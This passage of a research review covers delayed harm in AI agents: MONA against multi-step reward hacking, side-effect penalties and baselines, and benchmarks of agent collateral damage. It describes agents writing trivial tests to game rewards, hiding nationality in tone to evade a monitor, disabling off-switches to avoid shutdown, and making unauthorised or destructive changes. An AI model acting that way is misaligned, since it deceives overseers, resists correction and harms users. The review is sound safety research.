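Farquhar and colleagues see a danger in letting feedback depend on outcomes at all, even simulated ones. In their method with a discount factor of zero, called MONA (short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

in the current state s, where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's advance estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

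On day 0, r_I for deleting the logs is 1. If the overseer thinks the company will fail the audit with probability p, r_A is −20p. Archiving is still worth 0, so the agent prefers deletion only if p is below 5%. The true probability is 40%, so the overseer could underestimate it by a factor of seven and the agent would still keep the logs. But if the overseer has never thought of auditors, p is 0 and the agent deletes them.

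MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might switch off the disk alarm on day 0 to collect a bonus for going a month without alarms. The later bonus reinforces the first step under ordinary training, but not under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that the agent has an incentive to influence the reward and approval for its current step, but none to influence later states or rewards.

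The MONA experiments used agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In a programming task, the agent first wrote tests for a problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed them. It scored high during training but badly on separate, high-quality tests. The agent trained with MONA received the same kinds of reward and scored lower during training, but its code did better on the separate tests.

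In a second task, the agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent with ordinary training scored almost perfectly, and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality rarely flagged anything. The agent had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone, such as by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The agent trained with MONA stayed close to 70% accuracy.

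The agent also used this hidden code to exploit approval based on simulated outcomes. In that setup, a fixed copy of a model finished the task, and its loan decision determined the grade. In Liang and colleagues' similar procedure, a simulated customer finishes the task and an evaluator grades the result. This is harmless in the shop as long as the grade reflects what the customer needs, but if the grade is flawed, the chatbot could learn to steer the simulated customer towards whatever scores well.

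### What the overseer cannot foresee

MONA does not remove the agent's incentive to write the misleading report, because calling the logs "temporary files" raises the approval for that same step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent such single-step hacks and recommend combining it with other methods. They also warn that a harmful plan may consist of steps that each look best to the overseer at the time.

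Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equalled the true future value of an optimal policy, a MONA agent would behave optimally in the long run. So for a delayed harm like the failed audit, the weak point is the overseer's knowledge. A commenter under their blog post suggests showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. The overseer would then see that the agent had deleted the wrong directory, but not that an audit would fail three months later.

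An overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Farquhar and colleagues point out a risk in relying on forecasters who know more than the overseer. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the agent would be cheating. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick.

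In a follow-up to the camera experiment, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested what happens when the approval comes from a trained program. Heath first used the experiment's published data to confirm the original result. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with perfect approval led to none. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended behaviour and cheating. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval.

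Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. It does suggest that approval good enough to be useful is hard to produce, even on a four-by-four grid.

### Grading steps and grading results

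Developers can grade only the result of an agent's work, or they can grade each step as the agent takes it, which is often called process supervision. Grading each step did not prevent cheating by the agents with ordinary training in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, although it is sometimes proposed as a cure for reward hacking. These agents still cheated because training also credited each step with the rewards that came later. Such training encourages steps that look good and lead to a high score, whatever the score measures. To remove the incentive to cheat, developers have to grade each step and also stop crediting it with later rewards.

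The two kinds of grading catch different delayed harms.

| Case | Grading the deletion on day 0 | Grading the result after day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a written rule to keep the logs | Catches it if the grader knows the rule | Catches it if the audit fails |
| Nobody has thought of an audit | Misses it | Catches it, too late for this company |
| The agent deletes 1,000 files, each harmless alone | Misses it unless the grader looks at the whole plan | Catches it |
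| The agent takes the risk but no auditor comes | Can catch the risk | Misses it |
| The agent forges records to pass the audit | Can catch the forgery when it happens | Misses it, and rewards the forgery |
| The auditor comes on day 200 | Catches it if the grader foresees it | Misses it |

Grading results spares graders from having to imagine the harm in advance, but it requires many results. If three companies delete their logs and each has a 40% chance of being audited, there is about a 22% chance (0.6³) that none is caught. An agent trained on three such results would learn that deletion is safe. A grader who knew the odds could have marked down all three deletions on day 0.

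The two can also be combined without training the agent directly on results. After a failed audit, the company could investigate and tell its overseers to ask about retention rules before they approve another deletion. Outcomes would then have some influence on approval again, but to exploit this, an agent would have to mislead the investigators, which is probably harder than exploiting an automatic score. Someone still has to wait for the result, and postponed grading has its own practical problems.

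### Training on what happened afterwards

Several papers from 2026 train agents with hindsight, but most use only information available by the end of the task. *RELACE* (2026) assigns credit to each action by comparing the model's probability of choosing it with and without the run's final observation. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a teacher reassesses each action using the feedback it produced, and the agent learns to imitate that assessment. In the server example, the feedback available to both methods would show that the disk has more free space, but it would include the audit only if somebody kept the record open until day 90.

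*HINT-SD* (2026) studies where to place a correction after a run has failed. An analyser picks one step to change and writes a message about it. Agents did better when they received the message just before that step than at the start. A lesson such as "archive the logs first" might therefore work best just before the deletion. But the method starts from failed runs, so it would miss the cleanup on day 0, when it still counts as a success.

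*ReLiveGym* (2026) comes closer to the feedback that delayed harm requires. It replays weeks of real events to an agent that makes commitments along the way, some of which can be judged only later. One variant adds an entry to the agent's memory after each simulated day, listing the agent's past commitments, how they turned out and figures such as the number of false alarms. The agent can therefore learn from outcomes that arrive long after its decisions. However, replayed events suit forecasts better than actions such as deleting logs, because a recording of a company that kept its logs presumably cannot show what would have happened without them.

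Developers could also extend the training record beyond the end of the task. The agent would predict what happened to the server over the next 90 days, and the developers would score the prediction against the outcome. Rewarding accuracy matters because an agent rewarded for sounding worried could learn to write warnings and delete the logs anyway. The examples would also have to include the six companies in ten that never heard from an auditor. If every deletion in the training data ended in a failed audit, the agent might refuse to clear a disk.

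## Side-effect penalties and how they treat delayed effects

Grading results takes a long time, and an overseer's approval helps only if the overseer foresees the harm. A side-effect penalty reduces the agent's reward for changing things that its task did not require it to change, so nobody has to wait for a result or predict the particular harm. With a perfect penalty, the agent would keep the logs even if it knew nothing about auditors.

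The best-known methods for penalizing side effects date from 2018 to 2020, and their typical example of harm is a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. Delayed harms proved much harder to handle.

### Side effects and delayed harms

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes and that its goal did not explicitly call for. Unlike the definition of delayed harm, this definition does not depend on when somebody can observe the effect.

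| | Observable when the completion test runs | Observable only later |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the goal itself | A repaired machine still does not start | A repair fails next month |
| Harm to something else | The agent breaks a vase on the way | An auditor asks for the deleted logs on day 90 |

The failed repair is delayed harm but not a side effect, because the agent's task was to get the machine working. The broken vase is an immediate side effect. The deleted logs are both a side effect and delayed harm, since the agent could have freed the disk by moving them to an archive.

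Some side effects are harmless, and others are unavoidable, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Most of these methods therefore subtract a penalty from the reward rather than forbid changes outright, and a large enough reward for the task can outweigh the penalty.

### Three baselines

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of the proposals in one form. In state sₜ at time t, the agent receives

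R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ),

where R_spec is the reward the designer specified, bₜ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers have mainly used three baselines.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The environment before the agent began | The server as it was at the start of day 0 |
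| Inaction from the start | The environment as it would be now if the agent had never acted | Today's server if the agent had done nothing since day 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | The environment as it would be now if the agent had skipped its latest action | Today's server without the agent's last command |

The starting state is the easiest baseline to record, but using it penalizes the agent for every change around it, including changes it did not cause. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal nearby. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline may take the dish off the belt first. The paper calls this interference. On the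 server, an agent with the same baseline would lose reward whenever employees saved or deleted files, and could protect its reward by locking them out.

Both inaction baselines avoid this problem because the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. They differ in how they treat the agent's past actions, which matters a great deal for delayed harm.

### Measuring the difference

One way to measure a deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

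R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor. If y is out of reach, R is 0. A penalty for irreversibility is then 1 − R(sₜ; bₜ). It has its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has already broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking ninety-nine others.

Relative reachability corrects this by counting how many states the agent can no longer reach:

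d(sₜ, bₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max{0, R(bₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s)},

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states s. Suppose a server has two log files, A and B, no backups, and no discounting. It has four possible states, namely both files, only A, only B, or neither. If the agent deletes A, it can no longer reach "both" or "only A", so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it deletes both files, it loses three of the four states, and the penalty is 0.75. The penalty for irreversibility would be 1 in either case.

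Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use rewards instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent can still earn after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

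Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

which the method divides by Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), to make it independent of the size of the rewards, and multiplies by λ. The idea is that a broken machine in a factory gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. The auxiliary rewards can even be random. In one of the paper's simulated worlds, five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

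This penalty applies to increases as well as decreases. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, because avoiding shutdown lets it earn more of almost every auxiliary reward. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising increases can also prevent an agent from making useful changes.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Their method adds a reward for being able to complete a possible future task:

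r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the task would take from state s. β sets the weight, and D(s) is 1 if s is a final state and 1 − γ otherwise. An agent with only this reward would also take the customer's sushi, because some future task might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing so far, and count a future task as complete only if both could have completed it. If every action has a fixed result, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

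### Harm the agent could still undo

A falling vase is the standard example of a delayed side effect. The agent drops the vase from a high-rise building. A moment later the vase is still whole, as it would be if the agent had held on to it. By the time it hits the ground, the agent has since taken another action, and the vase would break with or without that action. A stepwise comparison, which checks only what the latest action changes, therefore finds no difference at either time.

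The measures above should do slightly better than this suggests. If nobody can catch the vase, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is safely on a shelf, so relative reachability falls as soon as the agent lets go. The stepwise baseline has more trouble with harm the agent could still prevent. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will break at the far end. If the agent can still take the vase off the belt, it can still reach almost every state it could reach before.

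The logs fit this second example. On day 0 the backup still exists, so the agent can reach every state it could reach before the deletion, and the undiscounted penalty is zero. On day 30 the backup expires whatever the agent does that day, so the stepwise penalty is zero again. The agent is therefore never penalized for the permanent loss of the company's logs.

An inaction rollout solves this by simulating what happens if the agent does nothing more. In a simulation that starts just after the deletion, the server's logs disappear permanently on day 30, while in one that starts without the deletion, they survive. The method compares the two simulations and penalizes the deletion on day 0 for the difference.

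Turner and colleagues compare the simulations at a single later step, so they miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead use a weighted average of the values at all later steps,

(1 − γ)(V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …),

where Vₖ is the value k steps into the simulation. This has no cut-off, but it brings back discounting. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps a day, the time from day 30 on has less than a millionth of the weight, and the lost logs vanish from the penalty.

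The off-switch example of Turner and colleagues shows how large the error can be without a rollout. The agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent is running. If it disables the switch at the first step, it can earn 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). If it does nothing, it can still disable the switch one step later, so by the paper's calculation it can earn γ/(1 − γ), which is exactly 1 less.

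But an agent that keeps doing nothing gets shut down and earns no more, so the penalty for disabling the switch should be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the experiments' γ of 0.996. Scaling also makes the penalty of 1 tiny. With the paper's standard λ of 0.67, it takes away less than 0.003 points, while reaching the goal earns 1 point.

The switch, conveyor belt and log examples all involve the same error. Reachability and attainable utility are both calculated as if the agent will act as well as possible from the next step on, so a harm counts as avoided for as long as the agent could still avoid it. The same assumption makes day 10 look safe in the server example, even though nobody is going to restore anything.

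### Limits of the simulation

Inaction rollouts can also be too pessimistic. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the simulation, it does nothing after taking off, so the method cannot account for how it would land. Likewise, an agent might plan to move the logs to temporary storage on day 0 and to a permanent archive on day 1. If the temporary storage empties every week, the logs disappear in the simulation, and a good plan gets a large penalty.

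Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would do next under its current policy. This would credit the agent with moving the logs on day 1. The simulation needs a better world model, because it has to predict the results of all the agent's actions, not just of doing nothing.

In many environments, running the simulation for longer also lets small differences grow, so after ninety days two simulated servers might differ in thousands of trivial ways. A penalty that counted all of them would be large for every action, even a harmless one, and the agent would do nothing. If the designers lowered λ until the agent started working again, the penalty might be too weak to prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues warn that designers who reduce λ in fixed steps can go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

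One proposed solution is to compare probabilities instead of single simulations. Random differences then largely cancel out, but in the running example, deleting the logs still raises the probability of a failed audit from 0 to 40%. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on this idea when they wrote.

Krakovna and colleagues see a problem with averaging over possible outcomes. Suppose a person walking into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person breaks the vase, and should not break it otherwise. An average over both cases cannot express this, so they would compare the agent's actions with what would have happened given the same chance events. In a simulator, that means reusing the same random numbers, but they do not know how to make this comparison in the real world.

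### The open door

Some delayed harms remain a problem even with a perfect simulation. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to go to the store, so it opens the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

When the agent opens the door, an inaction rollout correctly predicts that the vase will break, and the agent receives a penalty. It has to open the door anyway to do its task. At the next step, the door is already open, so the vase also breaks in the stepwise baseline. The agent therefore receives no further penalty for leaving the door open, and closing it doesn't cancel the earlier penalty.

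Suppose we deduct 5 points for the broken vase and 1 point for the time lost closing the door. The totals below count each effect once.

| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | −5 | −6 |
| Inaction from the start | −5 | −1 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent does better by leaving the door open. If the measure also penalises improvements, closing the door could lose the agent another 5 points, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. A baseline of inaction from the start gives the right incentive, because the vase stays whole if the agent never leaves the house.

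In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing online as Vika, 2020) gives a more dangerous version. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and then keeps moving unless the agent brakes. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The rollout penalizes the agent for the collision as soon as it accelerates. After that, driving through the red light is the default, so the agent has no reason to stop.

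An agent on a server could face a similar choice if it had to pause the nightly backups before cleaning the disk. With a rollout, it would be penalized for all the backups that would be missing if the pause continued. It would then have no incentive to switch the backups on again, even though that would take one command and the harm might not surface for months.

### Rescuing a vase and then breaking it

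A baseline of inaction from the start has the opposite fault. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for rescuing things people have thrown away by mistake. If it rescues a vase that would otherwise have been destroyed, every later step with the vase intact counts as a deviation from the baseline and is penalized. After collecting its reward, the robot can end the penalty by throwing the vase away.

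For example, suppose rescuing the vase earns 1 point once, and each later step with the vase intact subtracts 0.1. Keeping the vase for 18 more steps gives a total of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, while destroying it after two steps gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Doing nothing gives 0, so the best policy is to rescue the vase and then destroy it.

Researchers call this offsetting. It also produces delayed harm to the goal itself, as in the top right of the first table. A completion test run just after the rescue would pass because the vase would be safe, but the robot would later undo its work. A repair agent with the same penalty could have a reason to prefer repairs that fail next month, because the machine would have been broken without the repair.

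The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to destroy the vase, but also the incentive to close the door. Whether undoing an action is good depends on whether its effects were part of the task. The agent should close the door, which it opened only to get to the store, but it should not undo a rescue that was the purpose of its task.

Krakovna and colleagues propose using inaction from the start as the baseline and rewarding the agent for every step on which the task remains done. In the example, an intact vase would then earn the robot 1 point per step and incur a penalty of 0.1, so the robot would keep it. If designers cannot write such a reward, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent is rewarded. The baseline then contains a rescued vase, so keeping it incurs no penalty. But on the server, the reward might arrive just after the deletion,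 and the new baseline would contain no logs either. Vika's version therefore still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the task.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding an agent for every step on which the task remains done. The first, which is especially important for delayed harm, is that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting might also be high enough for the agent to ignore harmful side effects that occur after the task is complete. Second, many tasks have no clear state in which they are done. Third, an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

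Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which. The designer would mark the goal, and the method would prevent the agent from undoing anything the goal causes while letting it undo everything else. In the rescue example, reaching the goal causes the vase to survive, so the agent would have to leave it alone. An open front door isn't a consequence of reaching the store, so the agent could close it. This gives the right result in both examples, but somebody has to supply the graph, and the paper leaves tasks without a distinct goal state as an open problem.

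### What the gridworld experiments tested

Nearly all the early evidence comes from gridworlds, simulated worlds in which an agent moves between squares. Turner and colleagues used five, in which the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a moving pallet unrelated to its task. The table shows which versions of the method reached the best outcome.

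| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same without a world model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| With the starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| With inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalising decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
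| Relative reachability, with inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent without a world model learned its values by trial and error and compared actions only one step ahead. It failed the off-switch test because of the delay, as the calculation above predicts. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and with λ that high it never went to the goal in any world.

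The agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world and simulated events up to step 9. The off-switch acted after two steps. This is good evidence that rollouts can catch a short delay when the model is right, but little evidence that they can catch a ninety-day delay in a company whose backup schedule the agent may not know. The relative reachability agent did worse mainly because of its baseline and because it penalised only decreases in reachability. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test with their choices for both.

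In a 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of baselines and measures. Relative reachability and attainable utility both did well with the stepwise baseline in the sushi, vase and box worlds. All of Krakovna's agents with a starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone, whereas Turner and colleagues' agents disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left it alone because disabling it is irreversible. The two teams used different implementations, so even results in very small worlds may depend on such details.

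In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in worlds with sushi, a vase, a box, and coins behind several boxes. With exact calculations and a baseline, the agent caused no interference or side effects in the first four worlds. The fifth, with three boxes and three coins, required too much memory for exact calculations. There, an agent that used a neural network to estimate the values still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without any penalty.

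None of these worlds tested a delayed side effect. A vase breaks when the agent walks into it, and a box gets stuck as soon as the agent pushes it into a corner. On delayed effects, the paper's argument against the stepwise baseline therefore rests on the door example. The reasoning is sound, but no experiment in the paper shows how often such situations arise or how well an agent with a learned world model would handle them.

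### Work since 2020

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) makes the link to delay more explicit, although the delay is in the instructions. It studies an agent that learns its true objective only after some time and should, until then, keep its ability to complete a wide range of plausible objectives. This describes the server well if the auditor's request on day 90 is treated as an instruction that arrives late. An agent that had kept the logs could carry it out. The approach works only if the plausible objectives include something like "produce last year's logs".

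Classical planning, a branch of AI, offers another way to include such requests. A state is a list of facts, each action changes some of them, and a program searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. Klassen and colleagues describe a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, blocking the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The animals can get through if the truck cleans up a few squares.

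The planner can look for a plan that

- makes as few goals as possible unreachable for other agents;
- makes as few goals as possible unreachable for other agents that follow particular policies;
- changes as few facts as possible.

These objectives apply to the whole plan, so the planner gets credit for cleaning up the oil, just as an agent should get credit for closing the door. The objective about particular policies seems the most useful for delayed harm. An auditor might get the logs by asking an administrator to restore them on day 10, and a planner that assumed the auditor would do this would approve the deletion. If the planner instead assumed that the auditor would just ask for the logs on day 90, it would find that the deletion made the auditor's goal unreachable.

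Klassen and colleagues did not study delay as such, and the test problems were handmade, with facts about oil already in the model. For the server, someone would likewise have to include the auditor and the backups' expiry in the model. The researchers do propose that a system should keep checking, while it carries out a plan, which side effects have occurred or might still occur. On the server, such a check could detect on day 20 that the last copy was about to expire, if it continued after the cleanup was complete.

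*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reuses the stepwise baseline in a method for considerate agents. The method compares each action with doing nothing and averages the negative changes in a set of imagined values. Because the formula is applied to one action at a time, it probably has the same difficulty with the open door. It also leaves out improvements, so it would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown.

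*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight λ with one that the method adjusts during use, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It also lets designers replace the auxiliary values with any scoring function. Adjusting the weight could help designers avoid choosing λ by trial and error, but the adjustment would come too late if a deletion counted as a violation only when an audit failed. A scoring function that reflected the risk on day 0 would avoid this delay.

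For agents built on language models, researchers have studied the reversibility of individual tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software. *POLAR* (2026) scores each call by how someone could undo it. A call with an exact inverse gets its full weight, and a call that someone can only compensate for gets part of its weight. A call that uses something up or has an effect outside the system gets zero. A call that is reversible only within a limit gets its full weight if the limit still holds after the call.

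Deleting logs with a thirty-day backup seems to fall into this last group, so it would count as reversible on day 0 but irreversible if the backup had already expired. Both classifications would be accurate. But a guard that checks only at the moment of the call would allow the deletion on day 0, and nobody would check again on day 30. To catch the delayed harm, the system would have to record the deadline and return to it.

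Agents can also learn which tool calls to avoid. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training small language models on examples of actions they must not take. None of the trained models learned to ask for clarification in new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. An agent trained this way might learn never to delete logs if its examples included that action, but someone would first have to know that deleting logs was a mistake.

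### Delayed harms that no penalty of this kind catches

The failed repair is the clearest case. Without the agent, the machine would have stayed broken. When the repair fails, the machine returns to that state, so a comparison with inaction shows no difference. A penalty could cover spare parts that the agent used up, but the task reward has to account for the failure itself.

These methods also don't penalize harm that would have happened by default. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash at the next bend, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Similarly, an agent gets no penalty for deleting logs that the disk failure would have destroyed anyway, if the simulation runs long enough to include the failure. If the logs mattered, the agent should have copied them elsewhere. A safer default policy, such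 as following the road, would fix the driving example, but it is hard to define one that works for every task.

Many harms happen too far from the agent to affect its own options. Turner, commenting under Vika's post, gives the example of a vase on the other side of the planet, which would never affect the agent's estimates of what it can achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on networks that learn to care for others, makes a similar point about attainable utility and future tasks, which protect the agent's own options. A refund lost because of the missing logs, for example, leaves those options intact. Klassen and colleagues' planner avoids this problem by counting other agents' goals, but only for the agents and goals in its model.

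The size of a change can also be a poor guide to the harm it does. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and loses reward for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a large amount of harmless oxygen. Similarly, an agent that has to free disk space might delete one compressed archive instead of 10,000 temporary files, because this changes fewer files. If the archive holds the audit records, the penalty has made the outcome worse. Designers can give more weight to important files, but only if they know in advance which ones are important.

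By design, an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues argue that bad outcomes of inaction do not count as the agent's side effects, which is reasonable if the agent had no part in them. But suppose an administrator deletes the live logs by mistake, and the agent notices on day 29 that the last backup will expire the next day. The agent could save the logs with one command, but a penalty that uses inaction as its baseline gives it no reason to do so.

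## What tests of language-model agents have found

Researchers have tried side-effect penalties mostly in gridworlds, but they test language-model agents on more realistic work, such as answering email, running shell commands or managing a business. These tests usually end when the agent finishes its task. They can find existing damage that a completion test overlooks, like the leaked API key in the GitLab example, but not harm that appears later. A benchmark from November 2026 comes much closer to testing for delayed harm because it simulates a business for 90 days, and some of the agent's choices cost the business money weeks later.

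### Unauthorised changes in office tasks

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents make unauthorised changes while carrying out a request. Its benchmark has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and the paper calls any other change collateral damage, except for minor bookkeeping such as marking an email as read after replying to it.

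A program replays the agent's changes on a copy of the starting state and checks whether they reach the goal. It then compares each change with the list of authorised changes. In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's email complaining about a fault, which also has an open support ticket. Four of the eleven models in the study replied to the client and then added an unrequested comment to the ticket. A completion test that checks only for the reply would pass all four.

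Each model attempted every task once, giving 2,211 runs. The agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

The 12.8% depends heavily on how the benchmark scores ambiguous requests. In 45 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one object. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so any change it makes before asking counts as a violation. These tasks set no conditions for the goal, so the program counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. Of the 252 runs counted as meeting the goal while making unauthorised changes, 192 came from ambiguous tasks.

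On the other 156 tasks, 60 of the 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) made unauthorised changes. This is the better estimate of how often a run that passes a completion test has made such changes, because the ambiguous tasks had nothing for a completion test to check. On the ambiguous tasks, the models acted before asking in 38.8% of runs, although every model had been instructed to ask when a request was unclear.

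Success rates were a poor guide to which models stayed within their instructions. GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

The benchmark measures whether changes were authorised, not whether they were harmful. Some unauthorised changes may be harmless or even useful, as the comment on the ticket could be. People also do not always agree on what a request permits. Three reviewers judged 106 changes without knowing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the majority matched the program's verdict on 72 of those.

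In a follow-up with three models, new instructions told the agent to ask before sending anything outside the company or changing something the user had not named. This cut the rate of unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the rate at which the models reached the goal by 13 to 17 percentage points.

### Harmful success in coding tasks

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a run in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but also causes damage the user did not intend. In the main example, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. The script must be safe to run more than once without appending the same content again. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the source file after copying it, so the merged file is correct but the user has lost the original.

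Each of the 150 tasks has two hidden tests, one for the requested result and one for a particular kind of damage. To build the tasks, Chen and colleagues started with 200 ordinary shell-script tasks. A language model made a small change to each request, such as leaving out a detail or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test for the damage this might cause. An agent then attempted the new task. If it failed the task or did no damage, the language model revised the request and the agent tried again, up to five times in all. The agent completed the task but caused the damage in 64% of attempts to adapt a task for a particular agent when one model did the rewriting, and in 71% when another did. Other language models rated the 1,046 resulting tasks, and the researchers kept the best 150.

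They then tested four stronger agents that had played no part in building the benchmark.

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it with the damage | Completed it without the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

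The benchmark includes only tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused damage, so the 58.2% does not measure how often coding agents cause damage in ordinary tasks. The result shows that stronger agents often repeat the mistakes of weaker ones.

Some of the tasks are also flawed. Human reviewers examined 25 of the 150 and judged 21 valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the damage was unintended and the test for damage worked. If the same share of all the tasks (16%) is invalid, and every run on those tasks counted as a harmful success, the other tasks would still account for about 42 of the 58 percentage points.

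### Harm that spreads or builds up over several steps

One task in Hu, Tang and colleagues' *SABER* (2026) closely resembles the server example. A user asks an agent to deal with one project's old files in a cache that several projects share. One tool moves those files into quarantine, where people can still recover them. A faster tool deletes the whole cache, including other projects' files.

SABER has 716 such tasks, which run in isolated copies of realistic software projects. In 289, an attacker has hidden malicious instructions in the project's files or in a tool's output. In 186, there is no attacker, but the agent can choose a dangerous shortcut. In the remaining 241, a file or setting in the project indicates that carrying out the request would be unsafe, for instance because the database is in live use.

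Thirteen models attempted the tasks. Hu and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent made no progress or refused without good reason, so that a model cannot look safe by doing nothing. In the remaining runs, agents broke a safety rule in 70.1% of the tasks with hidden instructions, 68.3% of those with a dangerous shortcut and 82.5% of those with a warning. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, 54.7%. Every task offers an unsafe option, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work.

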